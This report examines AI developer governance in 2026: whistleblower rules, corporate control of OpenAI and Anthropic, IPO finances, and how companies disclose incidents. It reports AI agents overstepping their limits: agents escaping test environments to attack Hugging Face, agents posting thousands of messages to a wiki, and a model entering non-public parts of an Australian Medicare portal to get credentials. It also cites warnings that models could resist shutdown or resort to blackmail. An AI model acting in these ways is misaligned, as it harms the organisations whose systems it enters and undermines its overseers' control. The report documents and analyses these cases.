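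California's SB 53 adds legal protection, mainly for employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, federal authorities or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. California's general whistleblower law covers other employees, but it protects reports of suspected illegality, and breaking a voluntary policy is not necessarily illegal. The EU has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

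### One engineer's concern

Suppose Heron's developer has copied Anthropic's procedures. An engineer there finds that monitoring of how staff use Heron has been off for two weeks on one group of computers, although the latest risk report describes it as running everywhere.

The engineer first asks informally whether this is a breach. It may not be, because Anthropic's policy allows the company to depart from the safeguards in its risk report if it tracks and reports noteworthy departures. Nobody recorded this one, so she decides it probably is a breach and files a report. She sends it to the other executive because the Responsible Scaling Officer approved the work that required the change. She leaves out her name, but only three people could have seen the settings, and her manager will probably guess who filed it.

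The company must now investigate promptly, though the policy sets no deadline. The investigators confirm that monitoring was off. If they consider this a material safety risk, the company must promptly notify the board. If they think the gap was harmless because Heron was only correcting spelling on those machines, the board will hear about it in a quarterly update, perhaps three months later.

In either case the company has to take "appropriate and proportional" corrective action. It might only turn the monitoring back on, or it might also suspend Heron until someone has checked what the model did during those two weeks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would decide whether to suspend the model, even though the officer's own decision contributed to the problem. The engineer can't force a suspension. If she thinks they are wrong, she can go to the attorney general,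 but she would first want to ask a lawyer whether SB 53 covers her job as an infrastructure engineer.

A developer could improve this procedure with little effort by setting a deadline for the investigation and excluding anyone involved in the original decision. It could also send the board every report of a disabled safeguard within days, so that the timing did not depend on how investigators judged the risk.

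### How these arrangements fail

Anthropic's 2024 review is the best public record of small failures. Besides the late tests, the weak techniques for eliciting a model's abilities and the missing safety buffer, the company reported replacing the tasks it used to test autonomy without updating the policy that named them. It thought the new tasks were better and the old wording was ambiguous about whether switching to them required a policy change. Anthropic concluded that its policies needed more flexibility and that it needed to track its own compliance better.

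Anthropic changed the policy in response to three of the four lapses, and for the other it began tracking the gaps in its testing. Some of those changes were sensible, but a company that usually resolves a breach by rewriting the rule will find it hard to tell whether its staff or its rules are at fault. Anthropic now commissions an outside review about once a year of whether it followed its main procedures. The review should catch a missed deadline, but it might not catch a badly designed test that was run on time, because it does not assess substantive outcomes.

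OpenAI's best-known failure concerned resources for safety research. In July 2023, the company created a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI much more capable than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then, to be used over four years. In May 2024, the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had never delivered the promised share and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests.

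The pledge was also weaker than it sounded. It was a share of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023, so if the company's total later grew fivefold, the same amount would be only 4% of the new total. The wording also did not make clear how much the team should get in any year. A promise of a share of current computing power, reported every quarter, would be easier to check. Approval bodies need this kind of promise too, because they can't judge a model properly if the staff who test it lack the computing power they need.

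OpenAI reorganised its safety work again in July 2026. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* says that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving and that the safety teams would report to Glaese in her new job. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) called this the latest in a long line of safety departures and disbanded teams. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, argued that the change would give safety work "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. He may be right, because safety staff who join a project late often find that the main choices have already been made. However, one vice president is now responsible for both research progress and the safety work that may slow it down, so disagreements between the two may never reach the chief executive.

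The dispute over whether OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, is partly about words. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and divided its work among senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied this and told ETV Bharat (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026) that it had "strong research leaders" for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Constantin (*OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026) points out that the two accounts agree on this division of work, and that the Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

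Dividing the work helps because a virologist and a security engineer need different colleagues, but Constantin worries that no single team now has an overall view of the risks. Under the 2023 design, the Preparedness team combined its findings in reports for the SAG. A model that is fairly good at both hacking and AI research may be more dangerous than either result alone suggests. With a separate leader for each subject, Jain or the SAG would have to notice the combination.

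On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping their test environment before they attacked Hugging Face. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, while OpenAI responds that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has found. The allegations are untested, but if the case produces internal messages, they could show whether anyone warned of the problem and who decided to continue.

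Some objections don't fit any reporting channel. A noncompliance procedure deals with whether the company has followed its policy, so it is little use to someone who thinks the policy itself permits too much. That person can criticise a draft risk report and hope the directors read the criticism, or can leave and speak in public. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026, before his equity had vested, and warned that AI could kill all humans, NDTV reported. His resignation is not evidence that Anthropic mishandled a complaint. For people who object to the policy itself, Anthropic's promise not to silence former employees on safety is more useful than the reporting channel.

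## Shielding safety decisions from investors and boards

Coxon gave up unvested shares when he left Anthropic, but a company that holds back a model has much more to lose, because it has usually promised its suppliers money it expects to earn from future models. Directors who answer to investors may decide that a delay costs too much, and investors can usually replace directors who accept the cost. OpenAI and Anthropic have both given some of the power over directors to people with a stated duty to the public. OpenAI's arrangement collapsed within five days when its board used its power in 2023. Anthropic's has not yet faced such a test in public.

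### How money presses on safety work

Computing contracts probably put the most pressure on safety decisions. Anthropic had to describe its obligations in a prospectus for its initial public offering (IPO) in November 2026. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the computing commitments in the October version at roughly $800 billion. *Anthropic-IPO*, from the German finance site finanzen.net, gives a newer total of about $901 billion for all contractual payments, nearly all of them for computing power and infrastructure. About $71 billion falls due in the year after 30 September 2026, and $452 billion by the end of 2030.

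Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, or $68 billion a year at that pace. Its contract payments for the coming year are slightly more than that. Payments through the end of 2030 average about $106 billion a year, so its revenue must grow by more than half to cover these contracts, not counting staff pay.

A short pause would still be affordable. Existing models would keep earning money, and Mowshowitz counts $131 billion on hand before the IPO. But several of the contracts are non-cancellable, and about $35 billion would come due during a six-month pause if the coming year's payments were spread evenly. A pause of several years would be very hard to finance.

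Some of Anthropic's suppliers are also investors, distributors or rivals. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* lists commitments of $114.5 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, which all sell access to Claude through their cloud services. The largest commitment, $120.5 billion, is to the AI arm of SpaceX, which also owns xAI. Google, Microsoft and five chipmakers bought $26 billion of Anthropic shares privately, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Those shares carry no votes, but a supplier can still pressure Anthropic when a contract comes up for renewal.

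Anthropic's five largest customers provide about a quarter of its revenue, and many customers can stop spending at any time. A misuse filter that blocks too much legitimate work could therefore cost the company revenue within weeks.

OpenAI has to impress private investors before it goes public. It was seeking money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and told investors that growth had accelerated after it launched GPT-6 Astra, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). OpenAI's annualised revenue in late November was about $50 billion, almost 20% below its target, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by the finance site aktiencheck in *Anthropic Aktie* (2026). When a company's pitch to investors depends on its newest model, delaying the next one also makes it harder to raise money.

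#### The Pentagon dispute

Governments can punish a supplier in ways that other customers can't. In February 2026 the US Department of War (the Defense Department) demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on mass surveillance inside the United States and on fully autonomous weapons. The contract itself was worth at most $200 million, about a day's revenue at Anthropic's third-quarter pace.

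The department then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which threatened its sales to other companies that work for the military. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department within hours. On 27 August a federal court in California ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026).

The dispute was about what customers may do with a model, not about a capability threshold. But a government could use the same methods against a company that delayed a model or refused to remove a safeguard. Anthropic won in court after six months, and a company with less money might have given in sooner.

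### OpenAI's board crisis and the restructuring that followed

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. The nonprofit's directors controlled the subsidiary and had no duty to increase shareholders' profits. On 17 November 2023 they dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026).

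Fortune (2026) reports that after OpenAI's board removed Altman, nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* describes a pressure campaign by Microsoft, venture capitalists and staff, many of whom held valuable equity in the company. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

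The episode is weaker evidence about safety than people often suggest. Fortune mentions reports that safety concerns contributed to the dismissal, but OpenAI's March 2024 summary of an independent review attributed it to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The episode does show the limits of a board's legal power. The directors could dismiss the chief executive, but they couldn't run OpenAI without its staff, and Microsoft was ready to hire them.

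Critics also object to giving directors this much independence. Fortune compares OpenAI with Ben & Jerry's, an ice-cream maker whose owner, Unilever, had accepted an independent board to protect the brand's social mission. Seven US states sold nearly $1 billion of pension fund holdings in a political dispute over the brand. Fried, an academic critic of the arrangement, told Fortune that the directors could do what they liked, however much it hurt Unilever, and that Unilever could not easily remove them. The criticism is fair, but a board won't protect a mission from owners who can easily remove it.

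#### What the attorneys general required

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed a restructuring under which the nonprofit would have given up control of the business. In March 2025, a federal judge refused to block the restructuring while a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, went to trial. OpenAI decided in May to leave the nonprofit in control, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states.

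OpenAI's restructuring took effect in October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of those it affects. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received about 26% of the shares, then worth roughly $130 billion. Microsoft held about 27%. A shareholder with 26% can normally be outvoted, so the Foundation also has a special right to appoint and remove the company's directors.

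The attorneys general agreed not to oppose the plan on several conditions:

- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only its mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee stays with the Foundation and can require safeguards, up to halting a release.
- The committee's chair does not sit on the company's board but may observe its meetings.
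- OpenAI must warn the attorneys general before it makes significant changes to its governance.

The first condition is stricter than an ordinary public benefit duty, which allows directors to weigh a safety problem against the cost of fixing it. But most of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board at the time of the restructuring. When the same people serve on both boards, one board is unlikely to overrule the other. The Foundation also depends on the value of its shares in the company. A safety decision that cut the company's value by 10% would have cost the Foundation about $13 billion at the 2025 valuation.

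### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) in 2023 to help it pursue the long-term benefit of humanity alongside profit. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), a Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance piece by the lawyers who drafted the trust, the LTBT would at first elect one of five directors, then two and then three as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trust as a body of five members.

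The IPO added a separate source of power, a special share for the founders. Anthropic's October prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes five classes of share.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share. Together, 49.9% of the vote on general matters | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
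| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders, called Founder LLC | 50.1% on general matters | None |
| T | The LTBT | Elects and removes the Class T directors, who are a majority of the board | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on "certain limited matters" | None |

#### Counting the votes

General matters include shareholder proposals and the election of directors outside Class T. Each of the seven founders has one vote inside Founder LLC, and a majority normally decides how it votes the Class F share. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four founders can therefore control the share. Suppose public investors propose that Anthropic publish more of its risk reports, and four founders oppose it. The proposal fails even if every other shareholder and the other three founders support it, because those four control 50.1% of the vote.

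The founders have more votes than that when they agree. They own about 10% of the company, so if they also hold at least 10% of the Class A votes, their total is about 55%. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has much less power on his own than Mark Zuckerberg has at Meta, because he needs the support of three other founders to control the Class F share.

If no majority of the founders agrees, other investors decide. The Class F votes then generally follow the split among Class A holders, subject to a quorum, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, a news account of the final prospectus. If one founder left or abstained, the remaining six could divide three against three, and a proposal with 60% of the Class A vote would then get 60% of the total.

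*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes a board with seven seats in early October, four of them for the trust to fill. The table applies these numbers and ordinary Delaware company law to the main decisions.

| Decision | Votes needed | Who has them |
|---|---|---|
| Elect or remove the four Class T directors | The Class T share | The LTBT |
| Elect the other three directors | Most of the general vote | Any four founders |
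| Dismiss the chief executive | A majority of the board | The trust's four directors, if they agree |
| Merge with another company | A majority of the board and of the general vote | The trust's directors and the founders, who must both agree |
| Choose new trustees | A vote of the trustees | The trustees |

The trust has a majority on the board only if it fills all four of its seats. One was vacant in early October, leaving three directors elected by the trust and three by shareholders. The charter then in force gave the chief executive the deciding vote in a tie. So although the trust had the right to elect a majority, the directors it had elected could not outvote the others.

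The trust cannot give the company orders either. Suppose the trustees want Anthropic to withdraw a model and Dario Amodei disagrees. The trustees can take this up with the four directors they elected, but those directors have their own legal duties and may side with him. The trustees can then replace them. The new directors could order the withdrawal by four votes to three, and dismiss Amodei if he refused. The founders couldn't stop this through the general vote, but the model might stay in use for weeks while the trustees looked for new directors.

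#### Whether founders and employees can override the trust

The founders can't overrule the trust in an ordinary vote, even with the employees' support, though Mowshowitz says that the two groups can overrule it together. The founders already hold 50.1% of an ordinary vote, so they don't need the employees' Class E shares, and neither the founders' shares nor the Class E shares carry a vote for the Class T directors.

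Amending the charter in the normal way would also require the trust's cooperation. Delaware law requires the board to propose an amendment before shareholders vote on it, and the trust can elect most of the board. If an amendment would take away the Class T share's powers, the trust, as the holder of that share, also gets a separate vote and could use it to block the change.

Shareholders could override the original trust only through a special rule, which let a large enough majority change the trust without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique, objected that Anthropic had not published the details or shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. In the charter in force before the IPO, loops found no override and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

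The employee shares could serve this purpose. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) cites a report by The Information that the shares would break ties on some corporate issues. Mowshowitz read the full prospectus closely, so the override probably exists. But his claim holds only if the "limited matters" on which employees vote include the trust's powers. Even then, founders and employees could override the trust only by changing or abolishing those powers, because they could not outvote its directors on a particular model.

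This would leave the trust better protected against outside investors than against insiders. In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive and staff defeated its directors without any legal right to overrule them, partly because the staff had money at stake. Anthropic's founders had stakes worth nearly $150 billion at the IPO price, and the listing made thousands of other people millionaires on paper. If these insiders can override the trust, they can do lawfully what OpenAI's staff did by threatening to leave.

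#### When the founders leave

The founders' extra votes can expire. Libnanews reports that if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic takes back the Class F share without paying for it. Class A holders would then elect the directors outside Class T, while the trust would keep its seats.

The board's directors would also be split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Public investors would then need more than one annual election to replace all the directors they elect. This would make a hostile takeover harder, but it would also slow down investors who thought the board had become careless about safety.

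The choice of trustees will matter more once the founders have gone. The current chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, is a global health leader. The other trustees include the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, the national security expert Richard Fontaine and the physicist Christopher Stubbs, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. These trustees may be well able to judge whether executives are behaving responsibly, but they would need specialist advice to decide whether a technical argument about a model was wrong.

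### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic warned investors that its structure might lead to decisions that hurt its finances, even over the long term, and lower the value of their shares, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that the company's public purpose could also lead it to delay or abandon opportunities at shareholders' expense. These warnings give directors some legal protection, because an investor who bought shares after reading them would struggle to claim that a safety delay was a surprise.

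CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* describes warnings that models could resist shutdown or resort to blackmail, and that a catastrophic incident could exceed the capacity of the insurance industry. Anthropic also warned that new models might develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard. David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News that the company was asking investors to fund more autonomous AI while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

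Mowshowitz reads the same document as an attempt to sound like a normal company. In his view, Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He notes that Anthropic told investors it would accept embedded evaluators unilaterally, but would slow development only if the whole industry did.

His account is consistent with the long list of risks, because companies routinely publish such lists before an IPO and the warnings do not commit them to anything. The business plan is better evidence of what Anthropic expects to do. According to Mowshowitz, the core of that plan is recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic says it will lose to rivals without it. Anthropic is therefore asking investors to fund research that, by its own account, could advance faster than its safety tests.

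#### How the shares behaved

Investors did not visibly punish Anthropic for its safety disclosures. On 10 November it told them it had met its threshold for automated AI research. Eight days later it priced its shares at $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78. Share prices come from WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), The Korea Times' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026), finanzen.at's *Why Anthropic Stock Fell Again* (2026) and *Anthropic Aktie*.

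| Date in 2026 | Price | Compared with the offer price |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November, opening | $111.50 | 34% above |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | 17% above |
| 20 November, during trading | $87.28 | 5% above |
| 24 November, close | About $82 | 1% below |
| 3 December, close | $121.04 | 46% above |

The shares fell during a wider sell-off in AI stocks and reached a record close on 3 December. That night they fell about 3% on news that OpenAI had missed its revenue target. Before the IPO, estimates of Anthropic's value had also followed financial news. The Paypers reports that investors cut their estimates from up to $2 trillion after a briefing on the company's finances, and again after technology shares fell.

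This could mean that investors accept the cost of safety, or that they expect it to be small. We can't tell which from the price until a safety decision costs Anthropic a lot of money.

Share prices can influence a company even when shareholders can't win a vote. Anthropic pays staff partly in shares, and some could sell from the first day, so a falling price makes it harder to keep employees. The founders' wealth also depends on the share price, though they have pledged 80% of their equity to charity. *Anthropic breaks below $83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei sold shares worth over $280 million the day after the debut. The sale was about 1.4% of the holding that Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists for him at the end of September.

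### Founder control at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX

Other frontier developers protect their founders from investors without giving an outside body power over the board. At Alphabet, Google's parent, Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a narrow majority of the votes through shares with ten votes each. They can therefore replace the board that Google DeepMind's safety staff ultimately answer to. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had spent years seeking a more independent legal structure, but that Google had ended the talks.

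Protecting a company's leaders from investors doesn't always help safety. Zuckerberg controls about 60% of Meta's votes, according to Benzinga, and the company resisted shareholder activists who spent years raising children's safety at its annual meetings. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the issue, The Straits Times reports. More powerful shareholders might have made it act sooner.

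xAI has been part of SpaceX since February 2026. SpaceX listed its shares in June with a structure that concentrates power in Elon Musk. Safety staff at xAI, as at Meta, ultimately depend on one person's judgement. A controlling founder who takes a risk seriously can accept a large loss without asking anyone. If he doesn't, no shareholder or trustee has the votes to overrule him.

Outside investors have no more chance of winning a general vote at Anthropic than at Meta. But Anthropic's founders can elect only a minority of the board, so the trustees have a way to resist the founders that Meta's investors lack.

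### Whether these structures have changed a decision

In the strongest example, OpenAI dropped a plan to remove the nonprofit's control over the business after talks with two attorneys general. The attorneys general had power over OpenAI because a charity controlled it, so the original structure made a lasting difference even though the nonprofit directors' attempt to remove Altman had failed.

The Pentagon dispute is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders will accept a commercial loss to keep a rule. It is much weaker evidence that the trust protects safety decisions, because executives chose to keep the rule and might have done the same at an ordinary company. The dispute also came before the founders received their special share, so it doesn't show that the company needed this extra protection.

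No public account shows the LTBT stopping or delaying a model. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, even though the board had to consult the trust first. The trustees may have agreed that the promise was unrealistic, as Williams and Freund eventually did. The trust has since gained a role in choosing outside reviewers. This may prove more useful than its power to replace directors, which it is reluctant to use.

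Defenders of the trust can argue that its influence is hard to see because executives drop proposals they expect the trustees to oppose. This is plausible, and boards often work this way. Anthropic could make the claim checkable by publishing each year how often the trustees objected to a plan and whether the company changed it.

### Who can enforce a public benefit duty

Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a minimum holding can sue over whether directors have properly balanced profit and public benefit. At a private company, the minimum is 2% of the shares, which would have cost about $19 billion at Anthropic's $965 billion valuation in May 2026. At a listed company, it is 2% or $2 million of shares, whichever is less. The IPO therefore made it much easier to sue, because anyone who bought about 24,100 shares at the offer price could qualify.

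Such a lawsuit would still be hard to win, because the law protects directors' decisions if the directors were informed, had no personal interest in the outcome and did not choose something that no sensible person would approve. An investor could also use the duty to balance to sue a board for giving too little weight to profit. People whom a dangerous model might harm can't bring this kind of claim unless they own enough shares.

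State officials have more power over OpenAI than over Anthropic, because OpenAI's Foundation is a charity and OpenAI accepted conditions in 2025. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who negotiated some of those conditions, has sued the company over the Hugging Face break-in. No charity controls Anthropic. The original design of Anthropic's trust left enforcement of the trust agreement to the company and its large long-term shareholders, who all had a financial interest in Anthropic.

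A company can also give up its public benefit status. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had done so the previous year without announcing it. At Anthropic, the board and a majority of the general vote would have to approve such a change, so it would need support from the founders and at least some of the trust's directors.

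## Deciding what to publish and when

Shareholders, trustees and attorneys general can act against a careless developer only if they find out what it has done, and the developer usually decides how much they find out. The main things it can disclose are its safety framework, the system cards for its models, the rules meant to govern how those models behave, incidents, and the existence and abilities of models it has not released.

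| Disclosure | Main reason to publish | Main reason to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Outsiders can compare what the company did with what it promised | A precise promise is easier to sue over and more embarrassing to change |
| System card | Customers and researchers can check the company's claims about a model | Details of weapons tests could help someone make a weapon |
| Behaviour rules | Users can tell a fault from a deliberate choice | Attackers can look for gaps in the rules |
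| Incidents | Victims can repair the damage, and other developers can look for the same failure | Attackers could use the details before the victim has fixed the flaw |
| Unreleased models | Governments and software companies get time to prepare | Thieves learn what to steal, and rivals learn what is possible |

Companies also withhold information to protect trade secrets. This reason is strongest for training methods, because a rival that knows which technique worked can skip the failed experiments. It is weaker for test results, which reveal little about how to build the model. The risk of misuse is a good reason to withhold the exact questions in a weapons test, because they would show an attacker what to ask. Neither trade secrecy nor the risk of misuse justifies hiding an incident from the victim.

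Deciding what to publish is hardest for unreleased models, though companies now disclose some of them. OpenAI warned about GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability roughly four weeks before it began releasing the model. Anthropic covered its internal Model 2 in the August risk report but redacted forecasts about later models from METR's review.

### Rules for how models should behave

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution describe how each company wants its models to act. CNA reports that on 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation, and under it models should work out what users, developers and OpenAI want instead of following instructions literally.

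These documents describe how a company wants its models to behave. Critics can hold the company to that standard, but its models may fall short of it. OpenAI admits that its current models do not fully reflect the new Model Spec. A document may also leave out the models that matter most. The constitution Anthropic published in January 2026 covered only its mainline public models, while several of that year's worst incidents involved models the public could not use.

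### Late and missing system cards

A system card is most useful on the day of release, when customers are deciding whether to rely on the model. In 2025, three of the five main companies missed that date at least once:

- OpenAI released deep research, an agent that writes research reports, on 2 February and published its system card on 25 February.
- Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March and published a model card, its shorter equivalent, about three weeks later.
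- OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, and told TechCrunch that the model was not at the frontier.
- xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July and published a model card about six weeks later.

Google regarded its first release of Gemini 2.5 Pro as experimental, but the public could already use it. OpenAI's reason for not publishing a system card for GPT-4.1 is better, since a weaker model probably adds little danger. But OpenAI decided for itself that the model was not at the frontier, and outsiders would look for the evidence in a system card. A company could avoid both problems by publishing at least a short card with any model the public can use, including previews.

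### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The broadest comparison of what companies publish is an annual index run by researchers at Stanford and other universities. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Thirty-four indicators cover the resources used to build a model, such as data and computing power; 30 cover the model itself; and 36 cover its use and effects.

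The researchers contacted 23 companies, and seven submitted reports on their own practices. The team compiled reports on six others, including Anthropic and xAI, from public information. Two researchers then scored each indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then contest their scores, and this process raised scores by nearly ten points on average.

| Company | Model scored in 2025 | 2024 score | 2025 score |
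|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | 47 | 41 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | 60 | 31 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | Not scored | 14 |

The average across all 13 companies was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, so a company can disclose far more than the frontier developers do and stay in business. IBM sells mainly to other businesses, though, and such companies generally scored higher.

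The fall in the average is hard to interpret. *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), a news report in the Brazilian magazine Exame, warns that the criteria changed. Only nine indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers made several of the others stricter. But the same new list applied to every company, and Amazon lost 2 points while Meta lost 29, so the changes can't account for all of Meta's decline.

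According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of companies that agreed to submit reports also fell, from 74% to 30%. This affects the scores, because companies that prepare their own reports tend to do better. Anthropic did not prepare one but still scored highest of the five frontier developers. It disclosed everything OpenAI did except a public bug bounty and a policy on keeping and deleting data.

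Frontier developers are most secretive about how they build their models. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most 3 of the 34 points for resources. Google, OpenAI and xAI earned nothing for basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture.

The index is only a rough guide to safety, because it gives the same single point for disclosing water use as for naming the outsiders who tested a model's risks. It also penalises some justified secrecy. To earn the point for reproducible risk tests, a company must publish the code and prompts, which would be unwise for a biological weapons test. Someone judging a safety framework will learn more from a few indicators, such as those on risk thresholds, outside testing, incident reports and whistleblower protection, than from the total score.

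### How long companies took to report incidents

In 2026 several developers discovered that their AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, had entered other organisations' systems. The table shows in brackets the number of days from the last day of the Hugging Face attack to each event. A blank cell means the date has not been established.

| Incident | Event | Developer found out | Victim knew | Public account |
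|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July (7) | By 16 July (3) | Hugging Face on 16 July (3). Full reports on 26 August (44) |
| OpenAI and the Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August (54) | 10 September (83) | Late September (about 14 weeks) |
| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | By 30 July | | 30 July (3 to 4 months after the earliest) |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | | September (over 7 months) |
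| Google | May | | | September, after press reports (3 to 5 months) |

The Medicare dates are in Australian time. It was still 18 June in the United States when the breach happened, and counting from the American date to the Australian one gives 84 days.

Google confirmed its incident only after journalists reported it. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* adds that Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI reported incidents months after they happened. Slow reporting is therefore common in the industry, though the reasons differ. Anthropic didn't know about its fourth incident for most of the delay, whereas OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach for a month before telling the victim.

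Hugging Face announced the attack four days before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI admitted its part in July rather than wait weeks for the investigation to finish. The full reports, including METR's, followed on 26 August. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack and that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

Outside researchers also discovered what OpenAI calls the wiki incident, in which its agents left about 17,000 posts on a disused German website for software developers. The researchers published a report on 4 September. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the incident publicly, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The European Commission had received a report on the incident but would not say when, according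 to Fortune (2026).

#### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 OpenAI asked an experimental internal model about government spending on skin medicines in the state of Victoria. The model couldn't easily find the answer in published statistics and gained access to non-public parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to OpenAI, as reported in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics but no individual patient records.

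Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct how OpenAI reported the breach. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, 29 days later, using an address for tip-offs from the public. The agency did not know about the flaw until staff saw the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening.

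OpenAI attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The notice was still inaccurate. OpenAI wrote in the email that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but its public statement later that month listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. The agency would have been better off with an early notice and a later correction.

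On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company's response "was not good enough". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he said OpenAI had learned it was better to inform people "even with partial information". He also agreed that the breach might never have become known if OpenAI had not sent the email. Prompt notice is especially important because some victims have no other way of finding out.

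News of the breach was also slow to spread within OpenAI. Chief executive Sam Altman did not mention it when he met Australia's deputy prime minister in early September. Kwon said Altman did not yet know about it, although others in the company did, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*.

The Australian government did not rush to make the breach public either. The prime minister's office heard of it nine days after the email. On 18 September the agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI to agree that neither side would publish anything about the breach without the other's consent. A victim may want to be told immediately but still want the public to be told later, after it has repaired its systems.

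### OpenAI's disclosure rules

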